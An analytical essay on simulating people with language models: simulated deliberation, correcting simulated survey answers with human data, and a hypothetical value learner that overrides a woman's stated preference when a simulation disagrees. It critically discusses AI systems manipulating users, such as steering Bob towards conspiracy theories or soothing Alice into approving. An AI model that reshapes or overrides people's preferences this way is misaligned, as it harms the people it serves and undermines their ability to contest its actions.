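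Leaving out undecided people makes the real panel look more stable than it was. In the first survey 35.8% were undecided, and by the end only 3.3% were. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Most of the change came from undecided people making up their minds, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. A simulation that forces everyone to choose a side from the start can't show this. When "undecided" was an option, between 11% and 67% of the simulated citizens chose it at first, depending on the model.

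The models compared groups more accurately than they had on the other policies. Before the debate, they correctly identified which of two groups was more in favour of resuming in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons where the real difference exceeded five points. These profiles included party, which models rely on heavily. The models still missed the groups' actual percentages by 10 to 32 points on average. The test was also harsh in that real participants had three days with experts and moderators, while the simulated ones had two short summaries and three brief turns each.

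The source of an argument strongly affected whether it persuaded the simulated citizens. Jang and colleagues gave each of them an argument against its current position and varied only the label identifying the source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. A simulated neighbour who told Ines about the crèche might therefore influence her less than the same sentence with no speaker. The study has no human data for these labels, so it doesn't show how much people discount what their neighbours tell them.

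### Copying the opinions of others

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that models give other people's opinions too much weight. It builds on an experiment in which Americans rated how much they believed statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve open models repeated this as digital twins of 341 participants, built from demographic facts and a short personality test. Each twin completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases.

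The models changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly related to those of the matching individuals. To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues correlated the change in a rating with the distance between the first rating and the others' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and the highest was 0.55.

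This measure can be high even for someone who ignores everyone else. Suppose four other ratings are visible, all ratings follow the same distribution, and a person picks a new rating at random. If her first rating was unusually high, it was probably above the others' average, and her second will probably be lower. She will seem to have moved towards the group, and the correlation will be about 0.6. Some of the models' apparent conformity may be inconsistency, especially since the researchers used a setting that makes answers more random. In the prompt, the researchers also told the models to explain "your update", which implies they should make one, whereas people could leave their rating alone.

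The two studies are therefore more consistent than they look. In both, simulated people change their minds more readily than real ones, and some of the change may have little to do with what others say. Most of the models in Proma and colleagues' study were small, and all were given profiles with little detail, so more detailed profiles might work better. But the Korean study used newer models and found that adding life stories helped little.

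### Informing real people instead

The simulated debates did produce a range of arguments. GPT-6-sol's personas each gave about two distinct reasons in their first statement and four by the end, and about three quarters of the personas gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments for people to consider, but they had no human data to check whether real people hold those arguments. When simulating hill women, a model may give the reasons that outsiders attribute to them, so someone from the hills should check the arguments before they go into a briefing.

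A model can also discuss a subject with real people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. After about ten minutes discussing policy, people's average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. Opinions didn't show this pattern after the chats about travel. But the policy chats didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the deliberative polls had done so by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers suspect that the models agreed with people more than a political opponent would.

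The information test for Ines requires only facts about the plant and a second conversation. An interviewer could use a model to draft a list of considerations, such as the seasonal contract, the piece rates and the new crèche, check the list with women who work at the plant, and ask Ines again after she has read it. If she still says no, her preference has passed that version of the test, but the option-set test would still need to be done.

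## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Interviewing every woman in Ines's region would be expensive, but interviewing a few hundred would show how far off a simulation is. Rectification is a statistical method that measures a model's error on the people researchers interviewed, then subtracts that error from the model's estimate for everyone.

Suppose a model simulates 100,000 women from the region, and 62% of them want a paid job. Researchers also interview 500 randomly chosen women. The model predicts that 60% of these 500 want a paid job, but only 48% say they do. The model's estimate is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the region is 62 − 12 = 50%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach statistical calibration and the correction term a rectifier.

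The interviews alone would have given 48%. The corrected figure is 2 points higher because the model's figure for the 500 women is 2 points lower than its figure for the region. This suggests that the random draw happened to include slightly too many women of the kinds who say no. In symbols, the corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(Lⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Lᵢ)),

where f(L) is the model's answer for a woman with traits L, N is the number of simulated women, and n is the number of interviewed women, whose real answers are Yᵢ. The model's average error enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels even if it is large. This works only if both groups of women represent the same population.

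### How much a model adds to a survey

The correction removes the model's average error, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model is informative. If the model's predictions account for a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n interviews combined with the model give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) interviews alone. The 500 interviews are then equivalent to 556 with an R² of 0.1 and to 833 with an R² of 0.4. An uninformative model can make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone, so researchers often multiply the model's answers by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the estimate becomes 48 + 2λ, which is 50% when λ is 1 and 48% when λ is 0.

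Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three American survey questions. The questions covered how many calories people eat, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used four small models and 100 human answers per question. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true figure.

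| How the model produced answers | Uncorrected | Corrected, λ = 1 | Corrected, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt with demographic facts | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The corrected estimates depended mostly on the 100 human answers, not on the models. The best λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, for the persona prompts on the calorie question, so 100 interviews with the correction were as precise as 114 without it. Most of the other gains were below 6%. When λ was 1, every method gave less precise estimates than the human answers alone.

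Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers to the calorie question between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning made the estimates slightly more precise but less accurate. Researchers can't use the same answers for both, because a model usually looks more accurate on answers it was trained on, so using more answers for fine-tuning leaves fewer for measuring the model's remaining error.

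Subtracting the same amount from every group's estimate can also make some of the estimates worse. Suppose the model is 20 points too high for hill women and 4 points too high for an equal number of other women. Subtracting the average error of 12 leaves the estimate 8 points too high for hill women and 8 points too low for the other women, whose error has doubled. On Krsteski and colleagues' calorie question, the correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

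A larger test also found small gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, corrected predictions of 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and a national health survey, using census data on more than three million Americans. The best language models raised the effective sample size by 2.6% for health and 2.8% for opinions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey waves raised it by 12.2% and 7.5%. But language models don't need earlier answers to the same question, as the conventional models do, so they could be useful when a question is new. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

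### Calibrating a simulated experiment

Rectification corrects a level, such as the share of women who want work. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when researchers can also recover a treatment effect from simulated answers. It adapts a theory from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure as a surrogate for heart attacks, which take years to occur. In the paper, the simulated answer is a surrogate for the human one.

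The method starts with a human experiment in which researchers know each participant's real answer, Y, and simulated answer, Y*. From these they learn a calibration function, which gives the average human answer for people with traits l and simulated answer y*:

μ(l, y*) = E[Y | L = l, Y* = y*, G = 0].

G is 0 for the human experiment and 1 for the new, fully simulated one. Suppose the human data show that the real share of women who want work is 10 percentage points plus half the simulated share. A simulated share of 20% then stays at 20%, and a simulated share of 80% is corrected to 50%, so a simulated rise of 60 points becomes a rise of 30.

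The method relies on two assumptions, in which ⊥ means "is independent of":

- *Surrogacy*, Y ⊥ A | L, Y*. Among people with the same traits and the same simulated answer, the condition A makes no further difference to the human answer. This fails if the workshop changes women's minds in a way that the simulated answers miss, such as by letting them see neighbours bring home wages.
- *Comparability*, Y ⊥ G | L, Y*. Simulated answers have the same relationship to human answers in the new setting as in the old one, and the human data include the same kinds of people and simulated answers. This fails if the rule of "10 points plus half" holds in farming regions but not in mining regions.

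If both assumptions hold, the average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[μ(L, Y*) | A = 1, G = 1] − E[μ(L, Y*) | A = 0, G = 1].

Surrogacy lets researchers use the same calibration function in both conditions, and comparability lets them apply it to the new simulation. Because assignment to conditions is random, the difference between the two calibrated averages is the effect. The model's answers need to contain enough information to predict people's answers, but they don't have to match them.

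Random variation in the model's answers weakens the estimate. If the calibration is a straight line, the estimated effect shrinks by a factor of

R = signal / (signal + noise/K),

where the signal is the variance in the model's typical answers among people with the same traits, the noise is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and K is the number of answers that researchers average. If signal and noise are equal, one answer per person recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, suggest keeping all the repeated answers instead of averaging them, because their spread may also help predict the human answer. Their method still has to learn from human answers.

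Persson and colleagues tested calibration on headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted the click rate of each headline ten times. The shares in the last column are calculated from the estimated effects.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
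|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the two flexible methods at the bottom of the table closed the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But even the best estimate was about a third too small, so there could also be a real shortfall that the test failed to detect. The test also favoured calibration, because the human data covered both kinds of headline on the same website in the same years. An equivalent test for Ines's region would need surveys from many similar towns, some with workshops and some without.

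Researchers can check surrogacy on past experiments by testing whether the calibrated answers match the human average in each condition. Passing this test doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment. Persson and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data in which a new treatment affected the outcome partly through a route the surrogate didn't capture. The calibrated estimate fell 0.14 short of the true effect of 0.72.

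### How many people a prediction is worth

Researchers can also value a model by how many people they would have to survey to predict as well without it. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, call this number the equivalent sample size and define it as

N* = min {N : e_N ≤ e_LLM},

where e_LLM is the language model's average error and e_N is the average error of a conventional statistical method trained on N people. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of participants in a long-running American household survey, including their age, job, education, health and family. The survey wave came out after the model's training data ended.

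With 95% confidence, GPT-4's predictions of who owned a home were as useful as data from at least 590 people when compared with one conventional method, and at least 676 when compared with another. Its predictions of hourly wages were as useful as data from at least 17 or 20 people, depending on the method. For drinking alcohol, the figures were at least 41 or 59. For smoking, the lower limit was one person, so there was no evidence that the model's knowledge helped. The true values could be much higher than these lower limits.

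The estimate that GPT-4 is worth 590 people means that a conventional method needs training data from 590 people to predict individuals as well as GPT-4 does. Adding GPT-4's predictions to a survey is not equivalent to interviewing 590 more people. For a survey average, predictions increase the effective sample size by a percentage of the interviews already done. In Wei and Zhu's study, home ownership was among the most predictable opinion-survey outcomes, yet predictions raised its effective sample size by only 21% to 23%.

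*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) limits the number of simulated answers used to compute a confidence interval, so that the interval is wide enough to allow for the model's error. A million simulated answers would produce a very narrow interval, possibly around the wrong figure. For yes-or-no questions, the paper treats the limit as the number of people the model is worth.

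Gao and colleagues extend the equivalent sample size to treatment effects. Nobody can observe one woman's effect, but a randomised experiment provides a substitute. If a fair coin decides which women get the workshop, researchers score a yes as +2 with the workshop and −2 without it, and a no as 0. If 50% of women say yes with the workshop and 20% without it, the average score is

½ × 0.5 × 2 − ½ × 0.2 × 2 = 0.3,

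which is the true effect of 30 points. Researchers can therefore compare a model's predicted effects with these scores and find how much experimental data a conventional method would need to do as well. Gao and colleagues give only the theory for this extension. Applying it requires human answers both with and without the workshop.

### Checks before using a consumer panel

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* distinguishes between a simulated consumer panel that contains the wrong people and one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. If a panel has too many young city shoppers, a company can give their answers less weight. But reweighting won't help if the model exaggerates how much those shoppers want the product.

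The paper proposes three checks:

- *Overlap.* The company reweights the simulated panel to resemble its customers and calculates how much of the panel is effectively left. Below 1%, it should abandon the panel.
- *Agreement between models.* Several models should rank groups of customers in a similar order. If the correlation between any two rankings is below 0.5, the results probably reflect the models more than the customers.
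- *Calibration within groups.* In each group, a one-point difference in simulated answers should go with a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points in real answers.

The company then trusts the panel, corrects it or stops using it. Checking overlap and agreement requires no human answers to the question, so the company can use these checks to reject a panel but not to justify trusting one. For example, three models gave the same order for ratings of the Democratic Party, with Democrats' ratings highest, then independents', then Republicans'. But their estimates of Democrats' average rating were 55, 84 and 90 out of 100, when the real figure was 73. A panel can also match people's answers well on one task and poorly on another. Digital twins' answers had a correlation of 0.86 with people's on product prices but only about 0.39 on a well-known reasoning error.

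The paper's correction also requires a record of everyone the company invited to its survey, including those who didn't respond. It assumes that people with the same recorded details are equally likely to respond whatever their answer would be. The paper tests how much this assumption matters by hiding some of the human answers in real datasets. When which answers were hidden depended only on recorded details, the corrected averages were close to the truth. When it depended on the answers themselves, the corrected party ratings were off by more than 5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average less than 1% of the time. The same could happen in Ines's region if women who want a job against their husbands' wishes avoid the interviewer.

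An earlier version of the paper used a correction whose terms cancelled out, so the estimated error in the model's answers had no effect on the result. The corrected figures looked accurate because they came mostly from the human answers.

### When nobody has lived in the altered conditions

No one in Ines's region has lived there with a clinic and a workshop, so researchers can't measure the model's error under those conditions. Suppose the model estimates that 90% of women would want a job if the region had both. Researchers have measured only the model's 12-point error for the actual region, and subtracting it gives 78%. If the true figure is 60%, the model's original estimate is 30 points too high and the corrected estimate is still 18 points too high.

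If b(0) and b(1) are the model's errors in the actual and altered regions, the corrected estimate for the altered region is

E[Y(1)] + b(1) − b(0).

Interviews in the actual region measure b(0). Doing more of them makes the figure of 12 more precise but reveals nothing about b(1).

Borrowing the correction doesn't improve the estimated change, so corrected answers, like realistic ones, don't guarantee accurate effects. Before the correction, the model's estimates rose from 62% to 90%, or 28 points. After it, they rise from 50% to 78%, which is still 28 points, while the true rise is 10 points.

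A calibration function can change the estimated rise, because it can stretch or shrink the simulated answers. But if researchers learn the function only from women in the actual region, they can't test surrogacy, because no one in their data has experienced the other condition. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify in the cases where language models would be most useful.

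### Learning about the missing error

A partial remedy is to use the model's errors in similar cases to widen the interval around a new estimate, as Tan and Zrnic (2026) do in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*. Suppose 19 other regions gained employers, women there were surveyed afterwards, and the model's estimates were between 5 and 40 points too high. If the new region is like a random draw from the same collection, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The error has a 2 in 20 chance of being the smallest or largest, so it has a 90% chance of falling between 5 and 40 points. Subtracting that range from the model's estimate of 90% for the new region gives an interval of 50% to 85%, which is wide but contains the true figure of 60%.

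Tan and Zrnic tested their method on how warmly Americans feel towards political parties and other groups, using the model's errors on 33 ratings from an earlier survey. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the true averages. The widened intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended.

The guarantee weakens as the new case becomes less like the old ones. Researchers can give more weight to the most similar cases, but they can't calculate how much the guarantee has weakened, because that depends on the error they are trying to learn. Most experiments with both human and simulated results are tests of messages, so their errors may be a poor guide to the error for a workshop. When no one has answered the target question, *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) corrects digital twins using people's answers to other questions. If all of those answers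 came from people in the actual region, researchers can't use them to learn how the error changes in the altered region.

Women who have moved from a town like Ines's to one with a workshop can answer the survey under the new conditions, but many of them may have moved because they wanted work. Suppose 80% of these women want a job and the model estimates 95%, an error of 15 points. In Ines's region, suppose the model estimates 90% and the true share is 60%. Subtracting the 15-point error gives 75%, which is still 15 points too high. Women who moved for other reasons, such as a flood, would be a better guide.

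Families that moved could also provide some evidence about upbringing. If one sister was four when the family moved and another was fourteen, they had the same parents, but the younger one spent ten more years of her childhood in the new town. Researchers could check whether a model predicts how the sisters' answers differ across many such pairs. Sisters also differ in age and birth order, so the comparison would not be perfect.

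For the version of the option-set test in which a workshop opens next month, a small pilot would measure the missing error directly. If a government opened workshops in a few randomly chosen towns, interviews with 100 women would estimate the share who want work to within about 10 points, enough to detect a 30-point error. The women should come from several towns, because everyone in one town might be reacting to the same bad manager. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a pilot, n, to minimise

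n·c + N·ℓ·Pr(|τ̂ − τ| > κ),

where c is the cost per participant, N is the number of people whom the decision affects and ℓ is the loss per person from a wrong decision. The last part is the probability that the estimated effect, τ̂, misses the true effect, τ, by more than κ, the smallest error that matters. A larger pilot is worthwhile when mistakes are costly or the treatment is unlike anything in the earlier data.

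Even a tiny pilot survey can help when researchers combine it with past errors. Suppose 15 of 25 women in the pilot towns want work, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 79%. Tan and Zrnic suggest keeping only the overlap between this interval and the one based on past errors, here 50% to 79%. The two intervals' chances of missing the true figure add up to 15%, so the overlap contains it with a probability of at least 85%.

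If a pilot is impossible, researchers can report bounds instead of a single estimate. Bounds that assume very little may be too wide to use. For the Upworthy data, Persson and colleagues calculated a worst-case error of 330 percentage points for an effect that can't exceed 100. The error they observed was at most 0.013 points.

A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. If the model's error in Ines's altered region is within 20 points of the 12 points measured in the actual one, between 58% and 98% of women there would want a job, a rise of 8 to 48 points. No data from the actual region can justify choosing 20 points over 40, so it may be more useful to ask how much the error would have to differ between the regions to change the decision. If the government would build the workshop for a rise of at least 5 points, the estimated rise of 28 points supports building it unless the model's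 error is more than 23 points larger in the altered region than in the actual one.

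## What happens when a value learner relies on simulated preferences

A government deciding where to build a workshop needs only totals. A value learner that allocates training places has to decide about each woman, and it could use a simulation to decide how much weight to give her answer. For Ines, the procedure would be:

1. The system records Ines's stated preference, which is "no".
2. It simulates Ines with more options or better information and asks the question again.
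3. If the simulated Ines also says no, the system treats the preference as one that the real Ines would endorse.
4. If the simulated Ines says yes, the system flags the preference as adaptive and discounts it, for example by enrolling Ines in a course she didn't ask for.

Nobody seems to have built such a preference filter, although several systems contain parts of one. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates how a particular person would judge a chatbot's replies, using that person's earlier judgments, but only under actual conditions. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses simulated shoppers and counterfactual reasoning to test recommendation systems, and acknowledges that biases in the underlying model could distort the motives it infers. The system in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) infers people's motivations from what they do and acts on those motivations. None of these systems discounts what a person says when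 a simulated version of her disagrees. The case against a preference filter therefore rests on evidence about its parts, and a working filter could do better or worse than that evidence suggests.

### Two stereotypes

Suppose 1,000 women in the region say no, and 200 of them have adapted to having few options. The other 800 have reasons of their own, which outsiders may find hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live largely in seclusion and veil in public. The women say these practices limit their education and make them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty the practices express and the standing they bring. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

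A model that has learned about a group mainly from its critics may simulate members who long to leave. Models sometimes describe a group as outsiders see it, and outsiders can be badly wrong. *Surrogate Wars* cites a 2021 study in which 82.4% of physicians thought that people with serious disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people often rate their own lives much higher. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that exaggeration by patients can't be the main reason for this gap. Healthy people who imagine a disability focus too much on what would change and underestimate how well people adapt. A filter with the same bias would override people who are content for good reasons.

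The opposite stereotype is that a group is content with what it has. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts Amartya Sen's example of a health survey in India after the Bengal famine of the 1940s. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. A model that has learned from statements like these may simulate a widow who would still be satisfied if she had more food and a doctor nearby. The filter would then label her answer as endorsed. This is worse than having no filter, because her answer would appear to have passed a test.

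Suppose three simulators flag women's preferences as adapted. The first two use only a woman's group. One applies a stereotype of discontent and flags each woman's preference with probability 0.9, while the other applies a stereotype of contentment and does so with probability 0.1. The third uses evidence about each individual. It correctly flags 70% of adapted preferences and wrongly flags 30% of the others.

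| Simulator | Flagged | Flags that are right | Certified | Certified but adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype of discontent | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Stereotype of contentment | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Individual evidence | 380 | 140 (37%) | 620 | 60 (10%) |

The stereotype of discontent produces 720 wrong flags. Both stereotypes do no better than chance, because 20% of the women have adapted and a flag based only on the group doesn't distinguish them from the rest. If p is the share who have adapted, s the probability of flagging an adapted preference and f the probability of flagging any other, the share of flags that are right is

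s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)),

which equals p whenever s = f. For most flags to be right, s/f must exceed (1 − p)/p, which is 4 in this example. The third simulator manages only 2.3, so 240 of its 380 flags are wrong.

Even the third simulator may be unrealistically accurate. Its flags have a correlation of 0.33 with actual adaptation, whereas the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's answers to ordinary questions. The two correlations measure different things, but predicting whether someone has adapted is unlikely to be easier than predicting their answer to a survey question.

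### What a changed answer means

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't fix the filter, because step 4 treats a changed answer as a sign of adaptation. Suppose Ines would say yes if a workshop opened in her town next month, because only the bus had put her off. The filter would flag her even though she hasn't adapted, which is one of the mistakes Khader warns outsiders about. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book, gives her name for it, "psychologizing the structural". A neighbour who has adapted, and has never pictured herself in a job, might still say no next month, so the filter would certify her.

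Simulating a different upbringing would flag the neighbour's preferences as suspect, but it would also flag almost everyone else's. Most people would have different tastes in food, music and work if they had grown up elsewhere, but this doesn't make their present tastes suspect. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that all preferences are adaptive in some sense. It cites Martha Nussbaum's view that it is often good for adults to give up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer.

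Someone therefore has to judge which changes are improvements. Nussbaum discusses videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women their options. If the videos had taught women to stay indoors all day, we would not say they had corrected the women's preferences. We approve of the actual videos because we already think that self-respect and economic agency are good. Khader's definition includes such a judgment, since it counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing. The filter has no step for this judgment, but its developers make it without stating it when they decide which imaginary town to describe as better and whose answers to test.

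A yes-or-no answer also leaves out most of what would help to interpret it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic facts about what someone wants. Ines's "no" might combine a wish to be home when school ends, a low opinion of the plant's manager and a guess about what childcare would cost. A new nursery would affect only one of these. A system can't determine from one real "no" and one simulated "yes" which reason the simulation has changed, or whether Ines ever had that reason.

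### Circular evidence and hidden errors

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, AI systems that respond to those preferences may act on data reflecting entrenched discrimination. A preference filter is supposed to correct for this, but it relies on a language model trained on the same kind of data. People with few options wrote some of the training text, and outsiders wrote much of the rest. If widows who had too little food wrote that they were well, the filter checks other widows' preferences partly against those statements.

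Further training may add another distortion. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between simulated people were unrealistically harmonious and considerate, and concluded that models simulate how people wish to behave. It attributes this partly to training that rewards agreeable replies. A simulated Ines might accept a job because the people who rated the model's replies approved of independent women, or decline it because they approved of devoted mothers.

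The circularity is only partial, because training text also includes memoirs by women who left towns like Ines's and interviews with women who stayed. A model could learn from them how other options affect people. But calibrating the model on answers from the actual town can't show whether it has learned this, so someone would have to check separately.

Ines's own behaviour can't settle the matter either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a standard model of choice in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

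exp(β·U(c)),

where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. Suppose Ines values staying at home 1.39 points more than a job, and β is 1. She will say no 80% of the time. Now suppose she values the job 1.39 points more, but β is −1, so she tends to choose what she values less. She will again say no 80% of the time. No number of answers can separate the two explanations, because reversing the signs of both U and β leaves every probability unchanged. Work by Armstrong and Mindermann, which the paper cites, shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

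We reject the second explanation because what we know about human beings makes it absurd when applied to most people. "She says no but really wants a job" is much less absurd, so we need evidence beyond her answers to judge it. A simulated "yes" would be such evidence only if we knew the model was right about women like her.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They are concerned that as developers replace human judges with synthetic data and AI judges, people may lose ways to contest the values a system follows. If Ines complains that she never wanted the course, a system with a preference filter could treat her complaint as a symptom and simulate an Ines who is glad of the course.

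### When acting on the estimate changes the person

Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed while an AI system acts on them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and ask which version of a person should judge the system's actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. If the system scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

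Judging everything by a person's initial preferences avoids that result but causes another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them. Of the eight rules they compare, some lead to undesirable influence and the rest are impractically cautious, often allowing only inaction.

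A preference filter gives authority to yet another judge, Ines as she would be in an imaginary town. Carroll and colleagues consider only states of mind that some action could bring about. No action can give Ines a different childhood, so in the upbringing version the system would serve a person who can never exist, at the expense of the real Ines.

Acting on the filter's flags can also produce misleading evidence that they were right. Suppose the system enrols the 900 women flagged by the stereotype of discontent, and the course leads half of them to want a job, whether or not they had adapted before. Next year 450 of them say they want a job, so half of the flags seem to have been right, when only 20% were. Of those 450 women, 360 had held their earlier preference for their own reasons.

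If those 360 women are now glad of the course, their approval can't show that the influence on them was legitimate, since the influence produced it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. Approval at the time is also a doubtful guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. That may mean that short-term approval misleads, or that some people really want to defer.

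Taking every stated preference at face value isn't neutral either, because it can perpetuate the conditions that produced those preferences. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But someone helping a friend can usually ask her what she thinks along the way.

### The debate about paternalism

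Long before language models existed, philosophers worried that the idea of adaptive preferences would encourage paternalism. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes the concern that defining a person's good by her informed preferences will encourage policies that override what people actually want. Yet at least one such definition relies on preferences too idealised for any planner to use in practice. Language models weaken this protection against paternalism, because a planner can now ask a model for those preferences and get an answer that looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

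Khader thinks that public institutions should sometimes try to change adaptive preferences, but only by deliberating with the people who hold them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she says in her book that people might be persuaded to change such preferences after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. This test has to be done with the actual person, because persuading a simulated Ines doesn't persuade the real one. Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, since they often make reasonable choices among bad options.

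The reviewer accuses Khader of arguing backwards, from the claim that it would be wrong to tell people to abandon their cultures to the conclusion that their preferences must be autonomous. She also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the only thing wrong is the conditions. Khader admits that there is no easy solution when people still don't prefer to flourish after deliberation. A value learner would face the same difficulty if Ines considered everything and still rejected something its developers thought essential to a good life.

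If a system must never override an autonomous choice, how much that rule limits paternalism depends on what counts as autonomous. Some philosophers hold that severe constraints on a person's life take away her autonomy. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader argues that using such definitions to limit paternalism gives perverse results. A system that followed one would be freest to overrule the people with the fewest options. Narayan's much looser definition counts any adult's choice as autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or someone has literally coerced her. This would protect Ines, but it would also treat a wife's preferences as autonomous when she has given up having any opinions of her own.

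We can avoid much of the dispute by not asking whether the preference is defective. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. One of Sen's widows might rationally put her children's meals before her own, so that her satisfaction reflects what she cares about most, but she is still entitled to as much health care as a widower who complains. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, proposes requirements for the options a person has rather than for the option she prefers. By this reasoning, the government can provide a nursery because the town lacks one, without deciding that Ines is wrong about her own life.

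There are still reasons to estimate counterfactual preferences. A government that can afford either a nursery or a better bus, but not both, needs to know how many women would use each. Simulations estimate totals like these better than they predict individual preferences, and nobody has to overrule Ines to make the estimate.

### The case for simulating people anyway

People are also poor at working out what others would want, and officials who know Ines only from a form may have stereotypes of their own. The best evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often make decisions for unconscious patients. Researchers can't observe what an unconscious patient wants, so they describe hypothetical illnesses to conscious people and ask their relatives to predict their choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies,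 covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. Relatives were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and discussing the subject beforehand didn't significantly help.

This record motivates the closest real proposal to a value learner that relies on simulated preferences. Bioethicists had already suggested predicting patients' wishes from surveys of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on data about the individual patient instead. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies to critics of the idea but still describes it as something to be built. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*,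 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors in principle. But they wanted to keep making the decision themselves, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

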